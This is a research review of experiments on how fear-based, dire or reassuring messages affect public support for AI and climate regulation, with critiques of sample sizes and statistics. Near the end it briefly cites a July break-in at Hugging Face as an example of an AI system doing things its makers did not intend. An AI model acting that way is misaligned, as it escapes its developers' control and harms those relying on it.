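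In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others got sentences saying that it often doesn't. Everyone then watched two campaign videos, one of a train speeding towards a small girl and one of anxious children imitating a ticking clock. Kaplan reports in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that the people given the reassuring sentences were afterwards 29% more sceptical than the others and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint. Because the experiment randomised only belief in a just world, it can't show that the videos did worse than no video.

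Both experiments were also very small, with 22 or 23 people in each group. At that size, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is twice the average effect of fear appeals in health research. Unless the true effect is unusually large, any statistically significant estimate from a study this small will overstate it.

Willer has since made the same criticism in a paper with Abeles and colleagues (2021), *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*. It calls the original studies underpowered and proposes replications with 6,860 participants, nearly 50 times as many, but reports no results. It also describes the original finding more precisely than most accounts do. Among people who believed strongly in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism when they presented the problem as unsolvable and reduced it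 when they presented it as solvable. If that is right, a frightening message about AI that includes a workable law should not provoke this kind of denial.

Backlash among sceptics also matters less to a campaign trying to mobilise its supporters. Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund, the charity that made the videos, told Kaplan that strong messages help activate people who already agree. Two thirds of Americans already want more regulation of AI, so an AI campaigner could reasonably accept some irritation among the rest if stronger messages brought in more signatures from supporters.

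### How often large studies find backlash

Large studies rarely find backlash on average. No treatment in the 63-country experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues lowered average support for climate policy, and the main reviews of fear appeals in health found no general backfire effect. Support for regulation rose in all four AI experiments that asked about it and compared bad news with no news, although the rise was borderline in one.

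The people most likely to resist a message do not always do so. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment with 10,527 people. One message stated that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and another added that scientists agree it is a crisis. The first message corrected misperceptions about the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, and mentioning a crisis did not change this effect. Both messages worked better among people who leaned right or had less trust in climate scientists. However, the first message barely changed worry and did not directly raise support for public action, so the experiment is stronger evidence that these messages avoid backlash than that alarming people builds support.

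An average effect can hide a minority of readers who move the other way. Suppose a message raises support for regulation by 0.2 standard deviations among 80% of readers and lowers it by 0.2 among the other 20%. The average effect is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is what the AI experiments typically found. Researchers can't identify the 20% directly, because they can't observe the same person both with and without the message. They can only compare effects across groups defined by traits recorded beforehand, such as party or trust in government, and most AI experiments are too small to do that well.

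Reversals seem more common when researchers ask people for effort than when they ask for an opinion. The gloomy climate message reduced tree planting, health messages sometimes led fewer people to click through to a petition, and two of Battiston and colleagues' three speeches about AI lowered willingness to sign a petition. These results could have other causes, such as fatigue, but they are a reason to look for backlash in what people do as well as what they say.

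### Reactance

People may also resist a message because they dislike being pushed. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose want to restore it, and sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. He called this motivation reactance. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how angry or pressured a message made them feel, and what objections came to mind as they read.

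Reactance differs from the denial that Feinberg and Willer described. A reader can accept that AI is dangerous and still refuse to sign a petition because the organiser was overbearing. Perceived risk would then rise while willingness to sign fell. A researcher who hadn't asked about anger might mistake this for fatalism.

Messages about AI regulation may provoke less reactance than health advice, because a law on AI mainly restricts companies, whereas an anti-smoking message asks readers to give up something themselves. But some readers see regulation as a loss of freedom, as the conservatives in Engagious's groups may have done when they objected to bureaucracy. People who rely on chatbots at work could also feel that a pause would take something away from them.

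Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI talk with each person for about seven minutes to try to get them to sign a petition, a demanding test of whether pressure backfires. Signing rose under every strategy. Some people may still have resented the pressure, but on average persuasion outweighed any resentment, at least among paid participants. To measure reactance to messages about AI, a researcher could give the same article two endings, "you must demand that Congress act" and "Congress could act, and whether to write to your representative is up to you". If readers of the first ending were angrier and wrote fewer letters, the commanding language would be the cause.

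### Do people push away thoughts of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues blame the failure of extinction messages mainly on psychology. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. The argument about death is the most far-reaching because, if it is right, no amount of evidence about AI would make extinction an effective theme.

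They base it on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon introduced in the 1980s. The theory starts from the fact that humans know they will die. To control the resulting terror, people rely on a worldview, such as a religion or a nation that will outlast them, and on self-esteem, which comes from living up to that worldview. A reminder of death should therefore make people defend both more strongly. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about a neutral subject. Both groups then judge a person who has criticised their country, and those who wrote about death should judge the critic more harshly.

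Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a warning as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will attract attention, but that most people will then dismiss it. Their evidence on reminders of death comes from other fields, including research on advertising and conversations about cancer care. They also suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with messages about existential risk.

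The theory failed an important test in Many Labs 4, a project in which many American laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues. Writing about death did not make participants defend their country more, whether or not experts on the original procedure had helped design the replication. Supporters replied that the project had departed from its preregistered plan and that this had hidden a real effect. Even so, a result this hard to reproduce is weak evidence for a claim about most of the population.

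Many Labs 4 tested whether thinking about death makes people defend their values, not whether they avoid messages about death. People might well change the subject when someone mentions death even if the theory is wrong. But the study's failure to replicate the effect removes much of the reason to think that this avoidance is universal or that evidence cannot overcome it.

The theory also does not clearly predict that extinction messages will fail. If reminders of death strengthen people's existing values, reading about extinction should make people who distrust technology companies want more regulation and people who admire inventors want less. Opinions would then move further apart, and average support for regulation might not change.

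The AI experiments provide little sign that readers deny the danger. Extinction headlines raised readers' estimates of existential risk in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and Roniger's fear article did too, whereas denial should have lowered those estimates or left them unchanged. Roniger's readers did find the fear article less credible than the others, which could mean that they discounted the warning, or the article may simply have been less convincing.

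In the American experiment of May 2024, which excluded anyone who skimmed an article, the two article groups finished at similar sizes. If they also started at the same size, people did not abandon the article on AI's risks much more often than the one on its benefits. But the risk article covered jobs, health care and schools, and one about extinction might have lost more readers.

Trippenbach and colleagues also report that, in surveys, both experts and the public consider catastrophic AI risks unlikely. People may rank extinction last simply because they don't expect it. The Engagious groups support this explanation. Both scripts described catastrophe, but participants seemed to take it more seriously when the script cited a real break-in. If thoughts of death were the obstacle, better evidence should not have helped much. But the groups were too small and too different to settle the question.

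A more realistic test of avoidance would show people a page of news headlines and randomise whether the one about AI mentions extinction, lost jobs or a new product. Researchers would record which headlines people opened and how long they spent on each article. Campaigners could run the same test with online advertisements, then survey the people who clicked and, if possible, those who didn't.

### Fear, dread and helplessness

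Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, studied 418 British adults who had taken part in the 63-country climate experiment. At the end of the survey, participants rated how strongly they felt ten emotions at that moment, from 0 to 100. Holding gender and the other emotions constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in fear was associated with 0.20 standard deviations more support for climate policy, while the same increase in dread was associated with 0.24 less.

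Gradidge and colleagues suggest that dread is intense fear and makes people defensive, as in Witte's model of threat and efficacy. They recommend that campaigners increase fear but avoid dread. However, they did not randomise either emotion, and participants rated their general mood, not their feelings about climate change, after answering the policy questions. Each participant had already seen one of 11 climate treatments or a control text, and the researchers did not account for this in their analysis.

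This advice would be difficult to follow even if the figures were right, because a frightening message probably increases both fear and dread. On the published estimates, someone 20 points higher on both scales would score about 6 points lower on a policy scale that runs to 900, which is a trivial difference. The opposite signs appear only when the model compares people who are equally afraid but differ in dread, and there may be few such people, since the two emotions overlapped.

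The results could also be due to chance. The researchers tested ten emotions against three outcomes without specific hypotheses and found three links significant at the 5% level. One or two of the 30 links should reach that level even if none were real. Fear (p = 0.032) and dread (p = 0.010) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing ten emotions on policy support alone, which requires a p-value below 0.005.

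The study also measured helplessness, which is closer to fatalism than dread is. People who felt more helpless were slightly more supportive of climate policy, by 0.11 standard deviations, though that could be chance. The ten emotions together did not significantly predict how many pages of a tedious task people completed to have trees planted.

Researchers sometimes infer fatalism from behaviour without measuring it. In an essay on the website Resilience, members of the 63-country team described how people who think everyone is doomed might stop bothering to vote or get vaccinated, and wrote that this was "pretty much what we found". But none of the experiment's four outcomes measured whether people thought action would help, so the experiment can't show that the gloomy message reduced tree planting through a sense of futility rather than fatigue.

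### Telling people that AI is not like a human mind

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, advises campaigners to distinguish AI explicitly from human thinking, saying that this "reduces fatalism and fear". The advice appears in *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit published in August. The toolkit gives no data for the claim, so the evidence has to come from the underlying research, which FrameWorks describes in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) and a separate methods supplement.

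That research included three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. According to the supplement from FrameWorks Institute, the experiments tested 32 short texts, most of them about bias in AI. For each text, one group had to look at it for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing. Participants then answered questions about bias, misconceptions about AI, the importance of the issue, policies and collective efficacy. The supplement dates the surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, but also says that focus groups in August 2023 helped to refine texts after the first survey, so the last two surveys may have taken place later than stated.

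The questions were well suited to studying fatalism because participants rated statements about whether society could realistically reduce bias in AI, and similar statements about the government and corporations. The policies were specific, including a US Department of Artificial Intelligence and mandatory audits of training data, and participants were warned that some might raise taxes. This was a harder test of support than asking about "more regulation". Participants were not asked how afraid they felt, so the surveys could not have tested the claim about fear.

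FrameWorks has not published its results on collective efficacy or policy support, which matter most here. Its appendix reports only beliefs about bias and about whether AI needs humans. Two texts describing the people who choose AI's data, write its programs and interpret its results lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% and 6.2% compared with the control group, but only one of these effects met the usual standard of statistical significance. Another text, which compared AI to an echo of powerful people's interests, produced a 6.5% increase in the belief that biased AI can cause harm.

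Those figures are weak evidence even for the beliefs they cover. The graphs mark five effects as significant. If FrameWorks compared all 32 texts with a control group on all five sets of questions, it made at least 160 comparisons, and about eight would be significant by chance. The appendix presents only data that support the recommendations, so readers can't tell how many comparisons showed no effect or the opposite effect.

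Publishing the missing averages would help, but only about 225 people read each text, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.26 standard deviations or more. If a text raised policy support by 0.12 standard deviations, as bad news about AI did in larger studies, FrameWorks would have missed the effect about three times in four.

The case for separating AI from human intelligence therefore rests on a pilot survey, focus groups and interviews. In the pilot, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions and answered the questions again. Two definitions worked best at reducing the belief that AI is sentient. One said that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do", but the other described AI only as a process for finding patterns in data. A third definition, which said that AI can't make meaning or predictions as humans can,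 was not among the best. The pilot had no control group, and none of its questions asked whether people thought they could influence AI.

FrameWorks also reports that people given the definition with the consciousness clause were the most likely to say their understanding had changed. About one in five participants said so overall, or roughly ten people per definition if the groups were equal, so a few people's answers could explain the difference.

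The qualitative evidence is more relevant to fatalism. FrameWorks ran six focus groups with six people each, and two rounds of 50 short interviews. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. When they read that AI is not conscious, they seemed reassured and began to talk about it as something people can control. But they had just read the statement in front of a researcher and may have been repeating it out of politeness, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

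Whether this change counts as success depends on the campaign's goal. FrameWorks wants people to focus on present harms, especially to Black, Brown and low-income communities, and regards fear of an AI takeover as a distraction. For campaigners worried about existential risk, the same text would have lowered the perceived risk they want to raise. Hornsey and Fielding found that reassuring news about the climate also lowered perceived risk.

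The reassurance can also be disputed on factual grounds, because a system doesn't need to be conscious to do things its makers did not intend, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. Readers who know about the break-in may not believe a message implying that humans have AI under control. FrameWorks itself says that people who are told AI lacks human awareness may conclude that it is objective and free of error.

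FrameWorks could test its claim with data it already has. The first survey included three pairs of nearly identical texts, in which only one text of each pair said that AI lacks human awareness. Pooling the pairs would give about 670 people who read that clause and 670 who didn't, enough to detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations in collective efficacy. If the clause reduces fatalism, people who read it should be more confident that society or the government can reduce bias in AI.

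The second survey could also provide evidence about fear and hope. One text criticised the present state of AI, two described a better future and how to get there, and two more followed the criticism with the better future. This resembles Roniger's comparison of a fear article, a hope article and a mixed one, although FrameWorks' texts were shorter, were about bias and were not designed to arouse particular emotions. The results for efficacy would show whether criticism without a remedy discourages people.

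### Messages that call AI unstoppable

The toolkit also tells campaigners not to portray AI as "an unstoppable force beyond human control". Warnings that AI will escape control whatever anyone does portray it this way, and so do promises of unstoppable progress that people might as well adapt to. Both make regulation seem pointless, but the promises can do so without frightening anyone, so a manipulation check that measured only fear would miss their effect.

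Ballard and Lewandowsky (2015) studied climate projections that presented a harmful outcome as a question of "when, not if". FORRT's *When, not if*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that two later studies found no difference between this wording and the usual one. These studies provide little evidence about fatalism, because telling people that something will happen differs from telling them that they can't prevent it.

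Feinberg and Willer's "unsolvable" messages came closer to calling a problem unstoppable, and their results suggest that some readers respond by doubting the problem rather than resigning themselves to it. Sinclair and colleagues found that imagining a bad climate future raised people's intentions to act, but the future in their exercise was preventable. Neither study measured whether telling people that a danger can't be prevented leaves them convinced of it but unwilling to act.

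An AI experiment could do this by giving three groups the same article about losing control of AI. One version would end by stating that no law could prevent it, another by explaining how a licensing law could, and the third would not mention prevention. Researchers would then ask readers how likely the danger was, whether a law would work and whether citizens could get it passed, before inviting them to sign a petition. If the first ending caused fatalism, its readers would rate the danger as at least as likely as the other groups did, but they would have less faith in the law and be less likely to sign. If it caused defensive avoidance, they would rate the danger as less likely. Detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations on any opinion question would take about 1,100 people per version, and detecting a difference in signatures would probably take several times as many.
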